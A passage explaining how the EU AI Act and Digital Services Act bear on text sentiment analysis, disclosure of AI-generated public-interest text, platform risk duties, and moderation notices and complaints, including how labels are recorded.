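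The AI Act also restricts emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices. The European Commission's guidelines state that the ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools doesn't cover sentiment analysis of written text. The ban therefore doesn't apply to a tool like MORES Pulse or to an employer's program that scores the anger in staff emails, although data protection law may still limit what the employer can do.

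Since August 2026, the Act has also required organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The articles that Icard and colleagues collected predate the rule, and people who impersonate newspapers are unlikely to obey it.

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose to elections, public debate, public health and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, and take proportionate measures to reduce them. They must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service, for example by fake accounts. The Act doesn't require them to use propaganda detectors or to remove legal posts for being emotional or misleading, and it prohibits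 governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users write.

The Act's procedural rules address part of the dispute over labels. A platform that removes or demotes a post generally has to tell the author why and disclose whether it used automated tools. On all but the smallest platforms, authors can complain, and software alone can't decide the complaint. The Commission's public database of these decisions has a category for labelled content, alongside removed and demoted content. This suggests that, at least for record-keeping, the EU treats a label as a possible restriction even though the post stays online.
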